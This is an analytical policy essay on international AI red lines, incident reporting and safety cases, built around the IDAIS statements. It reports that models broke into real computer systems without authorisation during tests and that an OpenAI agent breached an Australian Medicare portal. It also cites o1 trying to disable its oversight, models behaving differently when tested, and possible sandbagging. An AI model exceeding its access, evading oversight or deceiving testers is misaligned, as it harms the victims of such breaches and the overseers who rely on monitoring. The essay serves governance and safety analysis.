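Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, which affected three organisations. The company disclosed the fourth on 9 September. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its released models have.

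The word "autonomously" in the Beijing wording seems to fit these incidents, because nobody had chosen the real organisations as targets and the models carried out the attacks themselves. It is less clear whether the attacks meet the requirement of serious financial losses or similar harm, since a break-in does not always cause either. But the line concerns what a model is able to do, and a model that can break into several real organisations by accident could very probably cause serious losses if someone pointed it at a more valuable target. An inspector would therefore have good reason to treat the underlying models as over the line.

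Anthropic could reply that its customers use a different product, one with safeguards. The Beijing statement does not specify whether testers should judge a model with its safeguards or without them. Testing with safeguards shows the risk from ordinary customers, while testing without them shows what a thief could do with stolen weights or what the developer could do itself.

The incidents are less worrying on deception. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. This is the company's own assessment, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation.

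According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search of 141,000 test transcripts missed the fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. An outside inspector could not have done this without the company's records. This matters for enforcement because a developer can miss a breach even when looking for one, and could hide a breach by choosing not to look.

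### Why did the Shanghai statement ask for verifiable lines?

In July 2025, the Shanghai statement called for "global verifiable red lines", which IDAIS describes as lines on actions that AI must never take. Concordia AI calls them "behavioral" red lines. Most of the earlier red lines from Beijing concerned abilities instead. Concordia AI also points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement said that some systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

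Breaches of a red line on behaviour can be easier to identify. If the rule were that an AI system must never enter a computer without the owner's permission, all four of the Anthropic incidents would be breaches, and nobody would have to estimate financial losses. Developers could still build models that are good at cybersecurity, which makes the rule easier for companies and governments to accept. However, regulators would have to keep monitoring models after release, since no test can cover everything a model might do.

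Verification matters most between rivals. If the United States and China both agreed not to build self-replicating systems, each would worry that the other was secretly building them, and a country that kept its promise could fall behind one that broke it. Dong Ting, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, sees this distrust on both sides. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that Beijing cannot separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that nobody outside can check.

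Dong proposes building ways of checking before trust exists, as the Cold War powers did with seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model they ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let them prove some of these facts to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data. Independent testers could repeat safety tests instead of accepting the developer's results. Dong acknowledges that the tools and rules are still at an early stage.

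AI is also harder to verify than many weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show what a model on a server is able to do. Developers update their models often, so a certificate can quickly go out of date, and Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Even then, governments would disagree about where to place the lines, and checking whether a system has broken a rule would not settle whether the rule was fair to both countries.

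### Will governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026?

In September 2025, a much wider group took up the idea in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, supported it. Its Chinese supporters include Tang Jie and Zeng Yi. Bengio and Russell also supported it, so the appeal partly continues the dialogues with a larger audience.

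The appeal set governments a deadline, which the IDAIS statements on red lines had not done. It left much of the detail open and asked governments to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, the immediate aim was fairly modest. A United Nations resolution would be enough, though a joint ministerial statement opening talks on a binding treaty would be better.

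As of early December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the date. They have moved closer in their general language. President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and the conference's final document, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), also refers to human control. But inspectors cannot enforce this principle until governments say which acts would break it.

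Even sympathetic experts have found that step difficult. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from one of the groups behind the appeal, sets out possible red lines in seven areas and says that the participants did not fully agree on them. Like the Beijing statement, it includes loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also includes lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, which the Beijing signatories had left out and which would probably make an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach.

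## What emergency preparedness did the Venice statement ask for?

In September 2024, the signatories in Venice asked every country to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. They wanted these authorities to write a joint plan for the worst cases. They also wanted a new international body to bring the authorities together and make sure each country takes some basic precautions. The proposal sets no deadlines or budget and does not define an incident.

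In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Under the scheme, Australia's leaders would probably have learned of the break-in about a month earlier. But the scheme would have done little to shorten the longest delay, which was the almost eight weeks OpenAI took to notice it.

The participants in Venice sought ways to enforce the red lines from Beijing, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The first of their three proposals was emergency preparedness, meaning the authorities, reporting channels and plans that states set up before a severe AI incident. The others were a Safety Assurance Framework, which would require developers to prove that their models are safe, and research into how to check those claims.

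### Why call AI safety a global public good?

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Street lighting is a common example. If a developer in California or Beijing prevents a disaster, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments spent nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and the world spends too little.

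The phrase "global public good" was already in the Ditchley statement, in which IDAIS (2023) called for public and private investment in AI safety and wide sharing of any advances. In Venice the signatories put the phrase in the title. They argued that the risks are global, so countries must treat safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. That argument is incomplete without the problem of free-riding. Each country can benefit from other countries' safety work without contributing, so it may have too little reason to act alone, which increases the need for countries to act together.

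The signatories asked for both shared research funds and minimum standards in every country, and there is a good reason to want both. One country can pay for research that everyone then uses, but prevention depends on everyone, because a single careless developer can cause a disaster however careful the others are.

Some safety work is not a public good. A company that makes its agents more reliable can sell more of them, and a government may see better control over AI as an advantage to keep for itself. The signatories asked states to separate cooperation on safety from their competition over capabilities, which is hard when the same research improves both safety and capabilities.

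### Why prepare before anyone knows the date?

The signatories wanted states to agree on preparations for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale". They wrote that experts expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and that many think this is imminent. A government that waits for experts to agree on a date could easily prepare too late.

This argument is most convincing for inexpensive measures such as a contact list, a duty officer and a rehearsed plan, which are also useful in smaller incidents. It is less convincing for detailed rules about models, because rules a government writes years early may not fit the systems developers eventually build. So far, events have supported the signatories' view. The Australian breach came only 21 months after the Venice meeting, and the agent responsible was doing ordinary research on medical spending.

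### National authorities

The first step was for states to "develop authorities" that can detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on their own territory. In English this could mean new agencies or new legal powers. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR published, specifies that countries should set up government departments, and the next sentence refers to them as regulators.

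A country can have an AI safety institute without having a regulator. An institute may be able to test models only if developers agree, while a regulator can demand records and impose penalties. The Venice signatories praised the new institutes and asked governments to fund them properly, but also said states must go further.

These authorities would presumably get most of their information from developers and the victims of incidents. The signatories did not say whether an authority could inspect a developer's computers, demand its logs or order it to switch off a model. They also did not say how an authority would divide work with existing cybersecurity agencies, which will often hear of an attack first.

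An authority in a country without frontier developers would mostly see an incident's effects, such as strange activity on a government server. Only the authority in the developer's home country could easily find out what happened inside the company. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the American and Chinese authorities, even if many other countries join.

### A global contingency plan

The national authorities would then write a global contingency plan, which sets out in advance who does what in a given kind of emergency. In the Chinese text, the word for "contingency plans" is the one Chinese officials use for their own emergency plans, so Chinese readers would have found this part of the proposal familiar.

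The signatories did not say what the plan should contain, who could declare an emergency, who would lead the response, or whether companies that rent out computing power would have to help.

Such a plan might have to deal with a model like the one that copied itself across three continents in the tests by Air and colleagues. If a model did this outside a test, a plan that started with a diplomatic note would be too slow. Officials in several countries would have to reach the machines' owners within hours, even at night, and get the machines disconnected. The developer would also have to share technical details quickly so that officials knew what to look for.

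Open-weight models are even harder, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Concordia AI describes their risks as an open problem in its summary of a workshop in Singapore, and mentions one possible approach, which is to block people from retraining a model for malicious purposes. Until something like that works, a contingency plan for these models would have to focus on protecting the likely targets.

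### The international body and its minimum measures

The international body would bring the national authorities together and help them develop and audit their regulations. It would also "ensure" that states adopt a minimal set of precautions, though the signatories gave it no powers of its own. They did not say who would belong to it, how it would make decisions, who would fund it or whether it would be part of the United Nations.

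The Venice statement treated emergency preparedness as a first step. In the longer term, it called for an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks, which would go much further than sharing information about incidents.

The table lists the four measures the authorities would adopt. The signatories named the measures but barely described them, so the entries on who acts and what information is shared are partly a reconstruction.

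| Measure | Who acts | What information moves | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Developers register with their national authority | Which powerful models exist, and who runs them | Which models count, and whether models used only inside a company do |
| Disclosure | Developers inform their authority, which may inform others | Probably test results and safety measures | What developers must reveal, and how much other countries may see |
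| Incident reporting | Developers or victims tell an authority, which tells affected countries | What happened, which model was involved and whom it affected | The deadline, how severe an incident must be, and whether military systems count |
| Tripwires | Developers or authorities watch for a condition agreed in advance | An alert that the condition has occurred | The conditions, and the response to each |

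A tripwire is a condition agreed in advance that triggers a set response. For example, authorities could agree that if an agent enters a computer system without the owner's permission, its developer must stop the agent within an hour, keep the logs and call the national authority. The set response distinguishes a tripwire from an ordinary alarm. The Chinese translation partly loses this distinction, using "early-warning trigger points" in one place and only "early-warning mechanism" in another.

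The text that IDAIS published includes incident reporting in its summary of the proposal, but not in the list of measures that the body would ensure, which covers only registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories left it to "experts and safety authorities" to set up incident reporting. The omission is probably loose drafting, but on a strict reading a country could meet the minimum without telling anyone abroad about an incident.

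### What would have happened in the Medicare case?

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then took both public and non-public data from the portal. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

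The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) adds the dates of the notice to the cybersecurity centre and the public announcement.

| Date | What happened | What the Venice scheme could have added |
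|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | A tripwire that stops the agent, if anyone is watching |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | A report to an American authority |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems | Notice from the American authority to its Australian counterpart, weeks earlier |
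| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | A contact who answers at once |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre hears of it | Joint work with OpenAI from the start |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute hear of it | A plan that says whom to call first |
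| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | A notice to other countries that might have the same problem |

Under the Venice scheme, the American authority might have known about the agent before it did anything wrong. OpenAI would have registered the underlying model and perhaps disclosed that it ran agents on the open internet without the usual safeguards. But this works only if registration covers internal models, which the Venice statement did not specify. The earlier Ditchley statement had called for developers to register powerful models before creating them, which would include internal ones.

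The next chance to act was during the break-in. A tripwire on unauthorized access fits this case well, but someone has to notice that the agent has crossed it. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review, and Services Australia did not notice it until the email arrived. The emergency proposal would not have required OpenAI to watch its internal agents as they worked. The signatories did ask for continuous monitoring in their Safety Assurance Framework, but only after deployment, and this agent was internal. The scheme would therefore probably have failed at detection, the most important step.

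The proposed reporting system would have worked much better after 12 August. If OpenAI had reported the breach to an American authority within three days, and that authority had called its Australian counterpart the same day, the Australian government would have known by mid-August. Its leaders instead heard around 19 September, about five weeks later. The three-day deadline is an assumption, because the signatories didn't set one, but any useful reporting system would need a deadline.

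A direct notice would also have been easier to understand. In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The company offered a briefing and said there was no evidence that the model had reached personal information. This helps a technician repair a website, but a government also needs to know that an AI agent broke in without being asked to, and whether it got into other systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent got into three others.

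Politicians had to improvise because there was no agreed channel. Officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

Australia is now planning its own version of what the Venice signatories wanted from each country. The government ordered a review to consider who must report AI incidents, at what threshold and through which channels (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Terms of Reference*). In November it accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only propose that officials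 consider mandatory reporting within a time limit, and that they create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027. The breach is enough to explain these plans, and nothing in the published documents connects them to the Venice statement.

### Enforcement through market access

The Venice signatories softened the Beijing demand that countries pass an audit to get market access. They suggested that the international body could set standards for checking whether countries enforce their own safety rules. States could then hold each other to those standards with rewards and penalties, of which market access was only an example.

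The Venice statement did not say whether a company or its whole country would lose market access. If the United States had refused to make its developers report incidents, Australia could have blocked all American models, which would have hurt many Australian businesses, or only models from developers that refused to report to it directly. The narrower penalty is cheaper and easier to defend. It is also closer to Australia's current plans. Bot Mutiny reports that the government is considering six obligations for AI companies, including rapid notice of incidents and independent evaluation of their models, and Albanese says the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

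A developer may decide that the market of a country like Australia is too small to be worth the trouble. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that smaller states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, argued at the same meeting that middle powers could pool their resources and market influence. A group of such countries with the same reporting rules would be much harder for a developer to ignore, though the group would have less influence over a Chinese or American developer that sells mainly at home.

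### Who would pay for verification?

The Venice signatories proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds because an authority that receives a report from abroad needs some way to check it. The money would pay for basic safety research and for methods to confirm a developer's test results and check whether its promised safeguards are in place, without exposing its secrets. Later, countries might use the same methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

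The signatories listed three kinds of tools: independent audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted researchers from several countries to build these tools together and try to break them. That is sensible, since a Chinese company might suspect that a reporting device on an American chip was spying on it. The software records, which resemble Dong Ting's later proposal, would have been the most useful in the Medicare case, because the Australian government had to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what the agent had done.

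In the official text, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version that Gardels printed in Noema, whose parent institute hosted the meeting, has a target of a third, the share that the signatories at Ditchley and in Beijing wanted for safety. The Noema version may be an earlier draft. If so, somebody weakened the most expensive request before publication, though nothing on record shows who or why.

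The statement is also inconsistent about who should pay for the research. In the summary, the signatories wrote that governments and philanthropists should fund it to keep it independent, but the detailed section adds corporations. Corporate money would make the funds larger, but developers would then be helping to pay for the methods others use to check on them, so the funds would need rules to stop donors from choosing the projects.

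### Would anyone report an embarrassing incident?

Companies have already kept quiet about some incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company then admitted it needed to be more open and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to publish.

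Governments have even stronger reasons to stay silent. If a military AI system got out of control, reporting it could reveal a secret programme to a rival. The Venice signatories did not mention military systems, and it's hard to imagine the United States or China reporting on theirs. For such systems the objection is right, and other countries would have to notice the effects for themselves.

The argument is less persuasive for commercial systems. An agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces, and journalists or the victims may well find out, so a developer gains less from hiding the incident. Governments can also make it less risky for developers to be honest. The Australian review suggested protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, similar to the existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Reports of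 near misses are especially valuable because they show what could go wrong before anyone is hurt. But a government that wants openness from others can be reluctant to be open itself, as Australia was when it published its review's recommendations and kept the findings private.

### How bad does an incident have to be?

The signatories wanted a contingency plan for "severe" incidents but did not define the word. A definition matters because public lists of incidents include minor ones, and an international body notified of every such case would soon stop reading the notices. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an incident monitor that includes *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (OECD, 2026), an entry about a four-hour fault that caused only inconvenience. ASD (2026), an Australian government cyber agency, discussed an AI assistant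 that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

Ranking incidents by the harm they cause would make the opposite mistake and place some warnings too low. Albanese said the Medicare breach had only a minor effect on people's privacy, so it might rank just above the gym booking. It was still a warning, because an agent on a routine task had broken into another country's government system.

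A better test would be what the AI system did. Companies would not have to report ordinary faults. If a system entered someone else's computer without permission, its developer would have to tell its own authority and the affected country within days. If people could no longer stop a system, every authority would need to know immediately. Countries could agree on a short list like this without first agreeing on which AI risks matter most. Participants at the Singapore workshop seem to have found the same obstacle. Concordia AI writes in its summary that views of AI risk around the world are fundamentally compatible, but that countries would struggle to agree on a single way of classifying the risks.

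### Could a body without powers make anyone act?

At the New Delhi meeting, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules have no effect without an agency that can enforce them. The Venice body would have this problem, because it could apply pressure only through the rewards and penalties its members were willing to use.

In the Medicare case, about 92 days passed between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to send its email, and the news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. A body with no powers could have helped shorten the last nine days by keeping a list of the right people to call in each country. A government would need to set a legal deadline for developers to get the email sent sooner, and require them to monitor their agents at work to find the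 breach sooner. Most of the delay could therefore be reduced only through national law, which supports the signatories' decision to begin with national authorities.

The international body would therefore have a smaller role than its description suggests, but a useful one. In New Delhi, OECD head Mathias Cormann called shared incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now. He said a common reporting framework, then still in development, could grow into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. The United States and China have since announced a channel of their own. The New Delhi meeting did not settle what legal authority an international centre would have, a question the Venice signatories had also left open.

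## What would developers have to prove about their models?

The Venice signatories wanted developers to prove that their most capable models are safe before releasing them. The proof would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Chinese developers have promised much less. By July 2025, 22 companies had pledged to set up safety teams and test their models, but each company decides for itself what counts as safe enough, and the pledge gives nobody the power to stop a release.

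### How the Safety Assurance Framework would work

Some developers already had voluntary policies under which they promised stricter precautions as their models became more capable, and the signatories wanted their Safety Assurance Framework to build on these policies and make them consistent. In the text that IDAIS published, the framework has roughly six steps:

1. Scientists and governments set early-warning thresholds just short of the red lines.
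2. Developers regularly test their models for dangerous capabilities. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. The developer of a model above a threshold submits a "high-confidence" safety case, with numbers that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems, it also covers the company's own incentives and lines of responsibility.
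4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records.
5. Monitoring continues after release, through automatic checks on the model's behaviour, a central database of incidents and reports on which critical systems use AI.
6. While the model runs, software checks that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and safely shuts the model down if someone uses it outside the approved setting.

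The thresholds provide a margin of error. If the red line is the ability to carry out damaging cyberattacks without human help, the threshold might be the ability to break into a weakly defended test computer. The signatories gave no numbers, and said scientists first had to agree more closely on the risks and the red lines.

Light testing makes sense for the many models that cannot do much harm, but this approach depends heavily on the tests that sort the models. A model that deliberately underperforms on these tests, or whose testers use poor tools, would stay in the lower-risk group, and its developer would never have to write a safety case.

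The signatories wrote that states "should mandate" testing and audits, but only that states "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case. Requiring that approval would turn the framework into something like a licence. The signatories were inconsistent about timing. In their summary, developers need a safety case before deploying a model, while the detailed section also lets states demand approval before further training. Only the second version would clearly cover an internal system like the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

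The signatories also suggested that engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. This duty would give an engineer firmer grounds for reporting a problem that an employer wanted to keep quiet.

### A safety case for a hospital agent

A company might build an AI agent to repair hospitals' computer systems. If the agent crossed an early-warning threshold by breaking into a weakly defended computer in early tests, the company would have to show that the agent will not break into computers outside the hospital that uses it.

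The company runs 3,000 simulated repair sessions, and the agent never tries to leave the hospital's network. If the agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So the company can be 95% confident only that the agent misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 sessions. If hospitals run 10,000 sessions a day, that still allows up to about ten such attempts a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean sessions. Even those would be weak evidence if the simulation differed from real hospitals, or if the agent behaved better when it recognised a test.

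The company therefore needs evidence beyond test scores. It could put a gateway between the agent and the internet, and show that it lets through at most one forbidden connection in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a break-in would happen in at most about one session in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But an agent that tries to get out may also look for a flaw in the gateway, so the gateway could be most likely to fail when the hospital relies on it. The company would have to show that the agent cannot read or change the gateway's software, and that skilled outsiders with the same access failed to get past it.

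The safety case would also list its assumptions, for example that the hospital has installed the gateway correctly and that nobody has stolen the model. Software can check some of these. Before each session, it could try to reach an outside website and stop the agent if the connection succeeded. The company would also need a plan for shutdown, because an agent that stops halfway through a repair could leave doctors without their patients' records. The company would have to state who can block the release and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch date.

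The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from a false assumption of this kind, that the models being tested had no internet access. An automatic connection check would probably have stopped those tests before a model reached a real organisation.

### Can anyone write a safety case for a frontier model?

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aviation and autonomous vehicles, adopted them later. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer usually writes the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and it then goes to decision-makers such as the company's board or a regulator. In established industries, engineers keep the document up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Under this practice, an AI developer that updates its models often would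 also have to revise its safety case often.

Nuclear engineers have an advantage over AI developers because they understand how a reactor works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in a system, and that engineers also need a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation. Nobody yet understands a large model in the way that the engineers who built the hospital gateway understand their system.

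Reviewers who took the Venice standard literally would probably have to reject every safety case that depends on a frontier model's own good behaviour, but if they accepted expert judgement in place of numbers, companies could get weak arguments approved. The version of the Venice text that Gardels printed in Noema has a somewhat softer definition, in which the developer shows openly that the probability of harm is low, but somebody still has to estimate that probability.

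The signatories argue that the developer should bear the burden of proof, as the operator of a nuclear plant does. A developer could fairly object that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous either. Still, the signatories' position seems right for models above a well-chosen threshold, because the developer has already found a worrying ability and knows more about the model than anyone else. Requiring such proof for all models would be unreasonable, and the signatories did not ask for it.

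The first convincing safety cases will probably rely on barriers around the model, such as the gateway, because engineers can measure how well these work. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such barriers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the gateway and delete the shutdown software. These developers would have to show that the model is safe without barriers, which in most cases means showing that it lacks the dangerous ability. Strict safety-case requirements would therefore be hardest to meet for the open models that Fu Ying has defended.

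### The Shanghai statement

By July 2025, examples of AI systems deceiving people had given the scientists a new reason to demand proof. The Shanghai statement presents several such examples and case studies, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories offered these as evidence that some systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

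Capability and propensity need different evidence. Researchers can show that a model is able to deceive by instructing it to do so, but to show a propensity, they have to observe it deceiving someone without being asked. Results suggesting such a propensity were public before the meeting. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that OpenAI's o1 model had attempted to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5% of cases.

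The signatories claimed only that "some" systems behave this way, so a few results like this are enough to support their claim. These results are much weaker evidence of how often models deceive people in ordinary use.

The signatories' warning about the future is harder to assess. Gu Yu (古雨, 2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, sets out their reasoning. They extrapolate from existing systems, which have deceived their developers, and warn that systems more intelligent than people may escape human control, or that criminals may exploit them, with catastrophic results. Deception is manageable while developers catch it, and better training may make it rarer. But its measured rate would also fall if a model became good enough at deception that nobody caught it, so a developer that reports less deception each year may not have made its models more honest.

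The same difficulty affects the first of the signatories' three requests, that governments require safety assurance from developers. This assurance would include rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring before and after release. If models can mislead their testers, evaluations before release are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, and monitoring becomes more important. The second request was for verifiable red lines.

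The third was for research on AI that is "safe by design", meaning that developers build safety in from the start instead of adding it later. The gateway in the hospital example is such an addition. A hospital agent that was safe by design would not try to break into other computers even without a gateway, and its developers could explain why. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose model like that, so the signatories asked for research rather than a rule.

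Shanghai AI Laboratory has started some of this research. According to Concordia AI, one of the laboratory's projects checks code written by AI agents using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Dong also sees promise in such proofs because they can show conclusively whether code behaves as claimed. However, the proof covers only the code, and the model that wrote it could still misbehave in other ways. The laboratory has also trained a model called SafeWork-R1, which its creators say develops "intrinsic safety reasoning", though an outside tester would have to check that claim.

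### What have Chinese companies promised?

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the main Chinese pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Each company promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, set up teams to assess risks, and have specialists try to break its models before every release or update. For large models, testing would focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making. The pledge also covers data security, secure infrastructure, openness about models and research on frontier safety.

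These are sensible steps, and several overlap with the Venice framework. The biggest difference is who sets the limits. The Venice thresholds would be the same for everyone, whereas the companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" for themselves, so a company can choose a baseline it already meets.

CAICT presented a revised version at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Concordia AI compared the two texts and found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth, which had been about advancing research on frontier safety, now also covers "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. But CAICT did not say which risks it meant, and it removed the original references to AI agents and robots. It also added a seventh commitment, to take part in international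 dialogue and share good practice.

The sixth commitment is therefore broader but less specific. A company could satisfy it by studying financial fraud, without ever testing whether its models can copy themselves or deceive their developers. One or two days earlier, some of the same CAICT staff had attended a meeting whose statement was entirely about deception and control.

Five companies joined the original 17: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Honor and Vivo are best known for phones, ZTE for telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin for cybersecurity. None is among China's leading developers of frontier models, so their joining adds little coverage of the models that pose the greatest risks.

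DeepSeek's position is less clear. It signed in 2024, and Concordia AI's account suggests that the original signatories are still listed. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both could be true if the website lists everyone who has ever signed and DeepSeek did not renew its promise in 2025.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies have kept their commitments. CAICT has published short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with no detailed information on what individual companies do. They describe the kinds of tests signatories run, but don't identify which company ran a test, on which model, or with what result. CAICT has said it will use disclosure and test verification to implement the commitments, which could help if it names companies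 and models.

Companies have a poor record of keeping a similar international pledge, the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu is one of those Chinese companies, and its two IDAIS signatories were better placed than most to carry out what they had asked for.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions a company intends to use as its models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explains that a framework covers a whole organisation, while a safety case covers one system. A company can therefore have a good framework and still release a model without showing that it is safe.

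### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Venice thresholds is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in July 2025. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. It uses red lines and early-warning indicators, which the laboratory calls yellow lines. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting.

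The laboratory published the framework alongside a long technical report on its tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the yellow or red lines. The report is much more specific than the company pledge, because other researchers can see which dangers the testers looked for and can dispute the methods. But the tests covered only what models can do and how they behave, while a safety case also has to cover the setting where people use a model, the barriers around it, and the company that runs it.

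The framework also comes with Zhou's "AI-45° Law", a theory of how safety and progress should fit together. It holds that AI should advance along a 45-degree line on a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Xinhua Silk Road's promotional article *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that short-term departures are acceptable, but AI should not stay below the line for long, or above it, since too much caution would hold back development.

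The slogan is a useful reminder that safety research lags behind, but using it as a rule has two problems. Safety and performance have no common units, so the angle depends on how someone draws the axes. The rule also allows a temporary shortfall in safety, which a threshold should prevent. Under the Venice framework, a developer with a dangerous model would have to wait for a convincing safety case, even if the industry was doing well on average.

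The laboratory also does other testing, and Xinhua Silk Road reports that nearly 100 models have gone through its safety platform. But the article's examples, a question about a nonexistent desert and another about taking an allergy medicine during pregnancy, test whether a model is reliable. Such questions are worth asking, but a model could answer all of them correctly and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. Readers can therefore learn little about frontier risks from the number of models tested unless the laboratory also says what it tested them for.

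### From a pledge to an approval

| | Venice framework | Company pledge | Shanghai AI Laboratory framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Scientists and governments | Each company | The laboratory and Concordia AI |
| Main evidence | Tests, then a safety case above a threshold | Tests before each release or update | Tests against yellow and red lines |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | The company, while CAICT collects general practices | Whoever uses the framework; the laboratory tested 18 models itself |
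| Who can stop a release | Independent experts, if a state gives them that power | The company | The developer |
| Status | A proposal to governments | Voluntary | Voluntary guide |

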